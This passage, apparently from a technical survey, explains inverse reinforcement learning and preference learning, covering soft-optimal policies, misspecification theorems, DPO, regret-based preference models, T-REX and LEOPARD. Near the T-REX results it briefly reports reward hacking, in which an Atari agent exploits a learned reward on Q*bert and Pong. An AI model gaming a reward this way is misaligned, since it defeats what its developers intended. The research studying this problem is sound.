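The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right than on the left. With a mean of zero and scale α, it satisfies

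P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/α − c)), where c ≈ 0.577.

The probability that no action is worth more than x is the product of these probabilities, each shifted by its own Q-value:

Π exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s,a))/α − c)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V(s))/α − c)),

where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α). This is the original distribution shifted by V(s), so V(s) is what the expert can expect from the best action before seeing the shocks. A tiny increase in Q(s,a) raises that expectation only on the occasions when the expert chooses a. The probability of choosing a is therefore the derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a), which is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), the soft-optimal policy.

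In this model, the entropy bonus is the average shock attached to the action the expert chooses. At B in the junction example, this average is log 2 ≈ 0.693. The expert likes going to B because one of the two exits is likely to be more convenient on any given day.

That advantage depends on the shocks being independent. If "left" and "right" are two doors into the same corridor, anything that makes one convenient also makes the other convenient. The second door then adds nothing, V(B) is 1, and the expert goes half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. The model also assumes that the shocks are independent over time, which is wrong for a driver with a lasting private dislike of some road. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel shape and independence over time restrictive, and say that economists adopt them to save computation. Other distributions, such as the normal, do not give simple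 formulas.

On a third reading, the randomness reflects the observer's uncertainty about the expert. Ziebart and colleagues followed the physicist Jaynes (1957), who recommended choosing the distribution that assumes no more than the data require. The soft-optimal policy is then a cautious prediction from the expert's feature counts, and the expert may have chosen its actions in any way. But on this reading the weights θ are only multipliers that make the policy's feature counts match the expert's, and interpreting them as preferences requires a further assumption about the expert.

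The readings imply different things about what is good for the expert. If someone locks the right-hand exit at B, V(A) drops from 2.099 to 1.693, although every remaining path still has a reward of 1. This drop of 0.405 is a real loss if the expert has private reasons for preferring one exit or the other, but the expert may have lost nothing if the entropy only expresses the observer's uncertainty.

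### What the observer has to know

The soft-optimal policy depends on the reward and the temperature α only through their ratio, so demonstrations alone can't distinguish someone who cares a lot but is erratic from someone who cares little but is careful. A known payment would distinguish them, because adding 1 to the reward for stopping raises the log-odds of stopping by 1 if α = 1 but only by 1/2 if α = 2.

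The discount factor is hard to establish after the fact, and published estimates for people vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Suppose the expert at the junction has γ = 0.9, but an observer assumes γ = 1 and knows every reward except the one for stopping. Going is worth 0.9 × 1.693 = 1.524 to the expert, who therefore goes 63% of the time. From this, the observer infers a reward of 1.17 for stopping, when the true reward is 1.

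Observers usually also assume that the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Methods that learn from recorded transitions without modelling them make the same assumption implicitly, as Rawat and Rust point out. If the reward is known, an observer can infer the beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players, assuming that a server wants only to win the game. They attribute the players' suboptimal serve locations to distorted beliefs about which serves win points. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would have to explain the same serves by a preference unrelated to winning.

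The observer also has to know which features matter to the expert and which actions the expert considered. A missing feature can distort the rewards inferred for other features, as the wrongly marked private road did on Google Maps. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found that if the observer is wrong about which options the expert had, the effect on the inferred reward can be catastrophic.

### When the expert is Boltzmann-rational

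Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert in Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best one. The randomness in the expert's choices represents mistakes it does not anticipate. At the junction, such an expert goes half the time instead of two-thirds of the time.

Suppose a learner is given every reward except the one for stopping, and assumes that this expert is soft-optimal. It calculates that going is worth 1.693. Because the expert takes both actions equally often, the learner infers that stopping is also worth 1.693, which overestimates the reward for stopping by 0.693. The excess is the entropy bonus at B, which a soft-optimal expert would count but this expert ignores.

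The error can change which action looks best. If the true reward for stopping is 0.8, going is the better choice and the expert goes 55% of the time. The learner infers a reward of 1.49 for stopping, and an agent that maximises the inferred reward without an entropy bonus will always stop. The same reversal happens whenever the true reward for stopping is between 0.31 and 1. Every reward that fits the behaviour under the soft-optimal assumption ranks the policies in the same order, so the reversal is not caused by the learner's knowledge of the other rewards.

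Real data may not clearly show which model is right, since the two predicted routes almost equally well in both the Pittsburgh and Google Maps studies.

### Which errors leave the reward usable

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which wrong assumptions about the expert are harmless. They analyzed a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward that would have produced the observed policy if the learner's assumption about the expert were true. Under their strict test, the assumption is harmless if this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. Under their lenient test, the two rewards only need to have the same optimal policies.

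| What the learner assumes | Errors that pass the strict test | Errors that pass the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| A soft-optimal expert | A wrong temperature | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description |
| A Boltzmann-rational expert | A wrong temperature | Any expert who takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| An optimal expert | None | None |

A wrong temperature only rescales the learned reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The error does matter if the reward must be combined with something in fixed units, such as a toll, or if the goal is to predict how often the expert will take each action.

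The Boltzmann-rational assumption does better on the lenient test because it implies that the expert's most frequent action in each state is the best one. A soft-optimal expert can most often choose an action that isn't the best. If stopping at the junction gives a reward of 1.2, stopping is the best action, but a soft-optimal expert still goes 62% of the time because of the entropy bonus at B. So an observer who trusts the expert to choose well most of the time, without knowing how it errs, has reason to assume Boltzmann rationality, though the learned reward may still rank the worse policies in the wrong order.

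A method that uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can fail even the lenient test under each of the three assumptions. A wrong discount factor is harmless, however, if the agent's actions never affect which state it reaches next. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a small error in the discount factor or transition probabilities is not guaranteed to do little harm, though in 2023 they had expected that it usually would.

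For this they needed a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting one from the other is a poor guide, because doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies. They therefore replace each reward with the smallest one they can get by shaping it or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. They then rescale both results to length one and halve the distance between them. The measure is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if the rankings are opposite. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 on this measure holds for all rewards. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

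Potential shaping explains the result. A reward that fits the behaviour still fits after shaping with a potential of any size, but the shaping cancels out only at the discount factor that the learner used. If the learner assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, the shaping leaves an unwanted reward of 0.01Φ(s'), which is 10 when Φ(s') is 1,000. Wrong dynamics can have a similar effect when rewards depend on chance. A bet that pays 100 on heads and −100 on tails is worth nothing on average with a fair coin, but it is worth 2 if heads comes up 51% of the time.

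These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a particular learner may do much better. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the error in the reward was only 0.17 because the observer knew the other rewards. A method that keeps rewards small, or builds them from a few features, is unlikely to produce a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might avoid the problem, but the true reward must then also satisfy the restriction.

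They also proved that if the expert's policy is modelled as changing continuously with the reward, almost identical policies can come from rewards with almost opposite rankings. At the junction, raising the reward for stopping from 0.999 to 1.001 changes the probability of stopping by only 0.0004, but it turns stopping from the worst choice into the best. The distance measure ignores how much reward is at stake, and an agent that chose wrongly here would lose only 0.001. The result is more worrying for a very erratic expert, whose behaviour may barely reflect differences in reward that are large enough to matter.

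### Making the model of the expert more realistic

Some researchers have tried to reduce these errors by adding known human tendencies to the model. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, meaning they are more impatient about short delays than about long ones, and Evans and colleagues (2016) developed an approximate version of this discounting for IRL. Singh and colleagues (2018) allowed for different attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

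Another possibility is to let the temperature vary from place to place. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a taxi driver looking for customers may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others, depending on the likely profit. They replace α with a function μ(s), learned together with the reward, so that

V(s) = μ(s) log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/μ(s)) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/μ(s)).

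At the junction, V(B) becomes 1 + μ(B) log 2. If the expert goes half the time and the other rewards are known, the inferred reward for stopping is also 1 + μ(B) log 2, which is 1.69 when μ(B) = 1 and approaches 1 as μ(B) approaches zero. The weighted model can therefore reproduce the Boltzmann-rational expert and recover the right reward, but the expert's behaviour does not determine which value of μ(B) to use.

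Bui and colleagues train the reward first, then train it together with the weights. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones on human and simulated demonstrations. This shows that varying the temperature helps with imitation, but an extra function also gives the learner another way to fit the same behaviour with the wrong reward.

### Demonstrators who settle for good enough

Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that people facing difficult decisions often satisfice, settling for an acceptable outcome instead of looking for the best one. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to demonstrations in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assuming only that each one was good enough for the person who gave it, by standards that may change with practice or fatigue.

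The imitator tries to do better than the demonstrations on every feature at once. The features measure undesirable things, such as distance from a landing pad. For each feature k, the imitator pays a penalty of

max(0, c_k (f_k(imitator) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1),

so the penalty disappears only when the imitator is better by at least 1/c_k. For example, with c_k = 1 and a demonstration that scores 3, an imitator that scores 2.5 pays 0.5 and one that scores 1.5 pays nothing. If all the penalties are zero, the imitator's behaviour is acceptable under any positive weights on the features. Poor demonstrations soon stop influencing training because they are easy to beat. The method doesn't need to know the weights or the standards, but the designer has to know which direction is better for each feature.

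Shah and colleagues tested the method with 100 demonstrations per task. Most came from partly trained policies, but one set for Lunar Lander came from non-expert human players using an Xbox controller. The table shows the average true return over three training runs.

| Task and demonstrator | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL | Satisficing, trained online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
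| CartPole, simulated | 116 | 70 | 200 | 15 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander, simulated | 113 | 164 | 256 | −416 | 268 |
| Hopper, simulated | 858 | 671 | 601 | 11 | 1,470 |
| Half-Cheetah, simulated | 686 | 1,283 | 1,595 | 768 | 1,591 |
| Walker, simulated | 891 | 526 | 489 | −3 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human | 173 | −75 | −254 | −197 | 193 |

The human players scored higher than the simulated demonstrators on Lunar Lander, but cloning and GAIL learned far less from them. GAIL's return fell from 256 with the simulated demonstrations to −254 with the human ones. Most tests in this literature use only simulated experts, and this result is a reason not to judge imitation methods on those tests alone. Skalse and Abate also cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models.

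The experiment is weaker evidence that people satisfice. The online version beat the human players, but four other versions of the same method scored between −487 and 6 on the same data. Shah and colleagues did little tuning, and AIRL scored below the demonstrators even on CartPole, so some of the low scores may be due more to poor training than to a wrong assumption about the expert.

Economic models with optimising agents have sometimes predicted human behaviour well. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted such a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is a harder test than predicting more of the control group's behaviour, because the data used to fit the model did not include the treatment.

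### Telling values from mistakes

All these models specify in advance what kinds of mistake the expert might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot work out both the expert's reward and the expert's pattern of mistakes from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair: a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Suppose the expert at the junction always stops. This could be a rational agent that likes stopping, a perverse agent that hates stopping and always does what it likes least, or a creature of habit that stops whatever the rewards are. Further observation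 won't decide between these explanations, because each can fit everything the expert would ever do.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the expert. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that if nothing is known about the reward, then whatever a helper does, there is some possible reward for which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

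The usual way out of such problems is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, by applying the planner to the reward. Apart from a short instruction to do this, no pair can be simpler than the policy itself.
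2. A few absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Another combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed policy.
3. The explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify which actions were mistakes. This is information that the policy does not contain, so the explanation should be more complex.

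Even if the third step fails, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back turns the reasonable pair into another pair of about the same complexity. This new pair predicts the same behaviour but implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want.

One objection is that this argument would also undermine physics. A record of the planets' positions has absurd explanations too, such as a law that simply lists them, but physicists readily prefer Newton's. Perhaps the shortest program for human behaviour likewise computes what a person wants and then how the person pursues it, in which case the reasonable explanation would be barely longer than that program. But the absurd pairs could use the same program to generate the policy, so they would be almost as simple. The ranking would then depend on small differences in length, which vary with the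 programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence and claim only that their results hold for reasonable languages, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

Another response is to limit the possible planners by assuming that apparent biases are sensible ways of saving mental effort, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

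The theorem does not rule out learning about biases with extra information. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the model of the expert and the reward in two separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Assuming soft optimality also avoids the problem, because it fixes the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone cannot justify them. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. For example, people who see a beginner give away a queen at chess conclude that the beginner wanted to win and made a mistake, although the moves would fit a wish to lose just as well.

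## Learning from preferences compared with learning from demonstrations

A teacher who is unsure whether a beginner gave away the queen on purpose can show the beginner two positions and ask which is better. The answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, and a learning algorithm has to assume a rule connecting answers to rewards. But this rule only has to describe how people choose between two options, while a rule for demonstrations has to describe how they plan and carry out a whole task.

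### A softmax over two options

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. If R(ζ) is the total reward of a path ζ, a person prefers ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability

P(ζ₁ ≻ ζ₂) = exp(R(ζ₁)) / (exp(R(ζ₁)) + exp(R(ζ₂))) = σ(R(ζ₁) − R(ζ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

An option that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 wins 95% of the time.

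Christiano and colleagues (2017) used this model to train neural-network rewards. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the three steps their method repeats. People compare short segments of the agent's recent behaviour, the reward network learns to predict their answers by minimising −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), and the agent trains on the updated reward.

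Maximum-entropy IRL also uses a softmax, P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ))/Z, but Z is a sum over every path the expert could have taken. A task with 20 two-way decisions has about a million paths, while a comparison has only two options, both known to the learner, so the sum takes far less computation. Fitting a reward to comparisons needs no planning, importance sampling or model of the dynamics, although training an agent on that reward still requires interaction with the environment or a model of it. Jeon and colleagues (2020) treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of noisy choice from different sets of options. With a comparison, the learner doesn't have to guess which options the person considered.

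### Direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models often collect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They fit a reward r(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, then use reinforcement learning to maximise that reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. If the whole answer counts as one action, the best policy is the soft-optimal policy with π_ref as the prior:

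π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Nothing follows the answer, so Q is simply r, and V(x) is β log Z(x). The sum runs over every possible answer, which makes Z(x) far too expensive to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. They first solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

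The first term is the log-policy reward, in the form that CSIL reads out of a cloned policy. The second is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

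Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on this loss, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the policy until its log ratio fits the comparisons.

The choice of β has a large effect on the policy. Suppose the reference model gives answer 1 twice as often as answer 2, but people prefer answer 2 three times out of four. The reward gap is log 3 = 1.099. At β = 1, the best policy gives answer 2 one and a half times as often as answer 1. At β = 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of answer 2 by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the policy almost never gives answer 1, although people preferred it a quarter of the time.

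Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine the reward only up to an added function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy, which makes sense because the model doesn't choose its prompts. In a longer conversation, an answer can influence what the user asks next, so that function would matter, as the unknown V(B) does at the junction.

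With models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, and matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### Summed reward or regret

Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment and ignore what comes before and after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) challenge this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment ends before the crash, so it has the higher summed reward, but few people would prefer it.

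They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret(ζ) = Σ (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)), and P(ζ₁ ≻ ζ₂) = σ(regret(ζ₂) − regret(ζ₁)).

The car that narrowly escapes did as well as it could in a bad situation, so its regret is low. Knox and colleagues define regret with the ordinary optimal values V* and Q*. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the soft values instead, so negative regret equals the sum of the soft advantages, Q − V.

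The models predict different preferences between single steps at the junction. Stopping has a reward of 1 and going has a reward of 0, so someone who compares summed rewards prefers "stop" with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The soft advantages are log(1/3) and log(2/3), so someone who compares soft regret prefers "go" with probability 0.67. With ordinary values instead of soft ones, both actions have zero regret.

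| Probability of preferring "stop" | Summed reward | Regret, ordinary values | Regret, soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with "go" alone | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Compared with "go, left" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three versions are equivalent for comparing complete paths that start from the same state in a deterministic environment. The values of intermediate states cancel, so the advantages along a complete path add up to its total reward minus V at the start. Since V at the start is the same for both paths, the difference between their summed advantages equals the difference between their total rewards. A language model's answer to a prompt can be treated as such a path, so DPO works the same way under all three versions.

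Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who learned the rewards and then judged short segments of a delivery van's route on a grid. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The geometric mean probability of the actual answers was therefore about 54% under summed reward and 57% under regret. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. When they learned rewards from these answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often with small datasets, while both models succeeded with large ones.

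Two later papers follow up on this result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids using summed reward to simulate human answers, because summed reward does not match real judgments. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, which includes a version of the Q-function but makes fewer assumptions than regret.

How people compare options also depends on the question they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of nine people about the same pairs of routes. Compared with people asked "Which path do you prefer?", those asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" gave answers slightly but significantly closer to summed reward. Those asked which path showed better decision-making gave answers closer to regret, but not significantly.

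Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a stronger effect. People trained on summed reward followed the assumed model more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to information about the reward that summed-reward comparisons leave out.

### Learning a policy from regret

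Calculating regret normally requires solving the planning problem again whenever the reward changes. Hejna and colleagues avoid this with the identity Q − V = α log π, which holds for any soft-optimal policy. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) inserts the log-probabilities directly:

P(ζ₁ ≻ ζ₂) = σ(Σ₁ γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t) − Σ₂ γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t)),

where the sums run over the two segments. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred segment relative to the rejected one. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action from the same state, with a reference policy added. The advantages that CPL learns always belong to some valid reward, namely the policy's own log-policy reward. With unlimited comparisons from people who follow the soft regret model, CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy.

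When preference data are limited, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the data. Behavioural cloning has the same problem outside the demonstrated states, where the data don't determine the policy, and the remedy is a similar preference for familiar behaviour.

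Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) was tested on six simulated robot tasks with artificial labels based on regret. The main comparison was with P-IQL, which learns a reward and then trains a policy on it from a fixed dataset. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when learning from the exact state, but the two methods were about equal when learning from images. CPL took 10.2 hours on images and needed 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and needed 9.6 million.

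Results with human labels were more mixed. The table shows scores on locomotion datasets, including those of Preference Transformer, another method that learns a reward first.

| Dataset | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
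| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on the second dataset because one person labelled it according to fixed rules instead of judging regret. They also had so few human labels that they trained a model to predict them, then used it to label many more pairs.

### What each kind of data determines

An observer cannot predict what the expert will do if B closes from any number of demonstrations at the junction. Comparisons of single steps can provide the missing information if people answer according to summed reward. With enough answers, the observer learns that "stop", "left" and "right" have equal rewards, each 1 higher than the reward for "go".

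These comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined, because adding a constant c to every reward changes none of the answers. With B open, the expert collects c twice by going and once by stopping, so the odds of going are 2 exp(c). The expert would go 84% of the time if c were 1 and 42% if it were −1. If B closes, each option collects c once, so the predicted chance of going is 27% for any c.

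If people base their preferences on soft regret, their comparisons determine only the advantages, which are the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities. The comparisons therefore contain the same information as unlimited demonstrations and leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Probability of going, B open | Probability of going, B closed |
|---|---|---|
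| Demonstrations | 0.67 | Undetermined |
| Single-step comparisons, soft regret | 0.67 | Undetermined |
| Comparisons of complete paths | 0.67 | Undetermined |
| Single-step comparisons, summed reward | Undetermined | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations and single-step comparisons, summed reward | 0.67 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the odds of going in the demonstrations are 2, so c must be zero and the observer recovers every reward. All the rows assume that α = 1 and that people follow the stated model exactly. Preferences and demonstrations complement each other only under the summed-reward model, which fits people less well.

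Knox and colleagues prove that regret comparisons identify the reward in the sense that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one in the original environment. This is a weaker standard than recovering the reward itself. They criticize summed reward on both theoretical and practical grounds. In grid worlds where episodes can end early, the unknown constant made the summed-reward method fail catastrophically until they added a correction.

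A learner can also mistake answers based on regret for answers based on summed rewards, an error that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. At the junction, this learner would end up with the log-policy reward plus an unknown constant. If B closed, it would make the same wrong prediction as a learner using the log-policy reward itself.

How much can be learned from summed-reward comparisons also depends on people answering inconsistently. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always picks the outcome with the higher reward ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last, so their answers don't distinguish the two prizes. If the answers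 are noisy, the size of the prize can be inferred from how often each outcome is preferred.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both preferences based on summed reward and preferences based on regret. In the case of a lottery, a learner can use the first to infer that winning is better than losing, and the second to infer that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Cost, and going beyond the expert

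Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, since a person who cannot land a spacecraft may still recognise a good landing. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration with 20 two-way decisions can provide up to 20. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) notes that conventional methods need many comparisons for each task. It proposes spreading the same effort over a range of training tasks, so that a new task needs only a few more comparisons. It also mentions language models as a cheaper source of these judgments.

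Collecting several labels from each pair of videos also saves time. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name the qualities that matter to them and compare two robot attempts on each one. Each label took roughly half as long as a single overall preference, because people could give several after watching one pair.

Comparisons also make it easier for the learner to outperform the expert. When demonstrations are consistently poor, maximum-entropy IRL tends to infer a reward that favours poor behaviour. A ranking of the same demonstrations shows what distinguishes the better ones, and the learner can look for behaviour that improves on them in the same ways.

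Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, draws pairs of short segments from ranked demonstrations, labels each pair by the ranking of the demonstrations the segments came from, and fits a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. It then trains a new agent on that reward. In most of their Atari tests, they used 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and ranked them by true score.

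| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The best demonstration is a more informative baseline than GAIL because GAIL's scores were so low. T-REX's largest gain was on Q*bert, but that result is the least convincing evidence that it learned the demonstrators' goal. The learned reward predicted true scores poorly there, and the agent succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. Such failures are typical when an agent optimises a learned reward beyond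 its training data, and they are why language-model developers penalise departures from the reference model.

Human rankings contained many errors. Online workers compared videos of the demonstrations, and the researchers used the most common of six answers as each label. Between 63% and 88% of these labels agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In another test, which used correct rankings of demonstrations by novice human players, it beat the best player in three of five games.

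### Using both kinds of data

A common way to combine demonstrations and preferences is to train on demonstrations first and then refine the result with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues (2018) did for Atari games. The second stage may lose information that only the demonstrations contained, which is one reason to train on both together. But two separate losses can pull the reward in different directions. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this problem in AILP, which adds a preference loss to adversarial imitation.

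Brown, Ek and Mullins turn both kinds of data into rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, treats each good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far. For a demonstration d, the model's probability is

exp(R(d)) / (exp(R(d)) + Σ exp(R(ζ))), summed over the agent's paths ζ and any lower-ranked demonstrations.

This formula resembles the maximum-entropy one, but its sum covers only paths the learner has already seen, so there is no partition function Z to estimate. For bad demonstrations the ranking is reversed, so they rank below the agent's attempts.

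The LEOPARD experiments used four simulated tasks with artificial demonstrations and comparisons. The version trained on both kinds of data received half as many of each as the versions trained on one kind alone. The table shows average true returns over 16 runs, excluding some outliers on Cliff Walking.

| Data | Half-Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
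| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |

Combining demonstrations and comparisons gave the highest average on Half-Cheetah and Cliff Walking, while demonstrations alone did best on the other two tasks. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The artificial comparisons followed the summed-reward model exactly, so human comparisons might have been less useful.

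LEOPARD did much better than training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. On Half-Cheetah, LEOPARD scored 5,650, while the best version of that two-stage method scored 1,540. But LEOPARD also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which the two-stage method could not use. With demonstrations alone, an older maximum-entropy method scored up to 849 on Cliff Walking, compared with LEOPARD's 580.

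Recent robotics results suggest that a modest number of demonstrations can be effective when combined with comparisons. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes a method that improves an existing robot policy using automatically generated comparisons. The table shows the method's success rates in per cent on three tasks.

| Demonstrations | Lift | Can | Square |
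|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| 0 | 32.7 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 |

On the first two tasks, 40 demonstrations gave nearly all of the benefit. Even the version with zero training demonstrations used a few reference demonstrations to generate its comparisons, so it does not show how well comparisons work without demonstrations.

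A robot can also use the demonstrations to decide what to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and carefully keeps the coffee away from a laptop, but gives little thought to its distance from people. An ordinary learner would draw conclusions about both distances, then use its first questions to correct the one about people.

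Their robot instead sorts the task's features into carefully taught, neglected, and irrelevant ones, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgment of the features' relevance. Its initial belief about the reward weights is a Gaussian distribution that keeps what the demonstrations showed about the carefully taught features, is completely flat for the neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. It usually shows the person two paths that differ in a neglected feature, and it also tells them which feature to look at.

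In simulation, this starting belief improved on the standard approach by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people attended to exactly the features the robot mentioned, which real people may not do. But in a user study, the starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

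## Demonstrations for language models

Direct preference optimisation treats a language model's whole answer as one action. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action instead, writing becomes a sequence of decisions, and any human-written text is a demonstration.

### Text as a decision problem

The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token from a fixed vocabulary. The environment only appends that token, so the dynamics are deterministic and known. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The junction example corresponds to a language model with a four-word vocabulary that can write three texts: "stop", "go left" and "go right".

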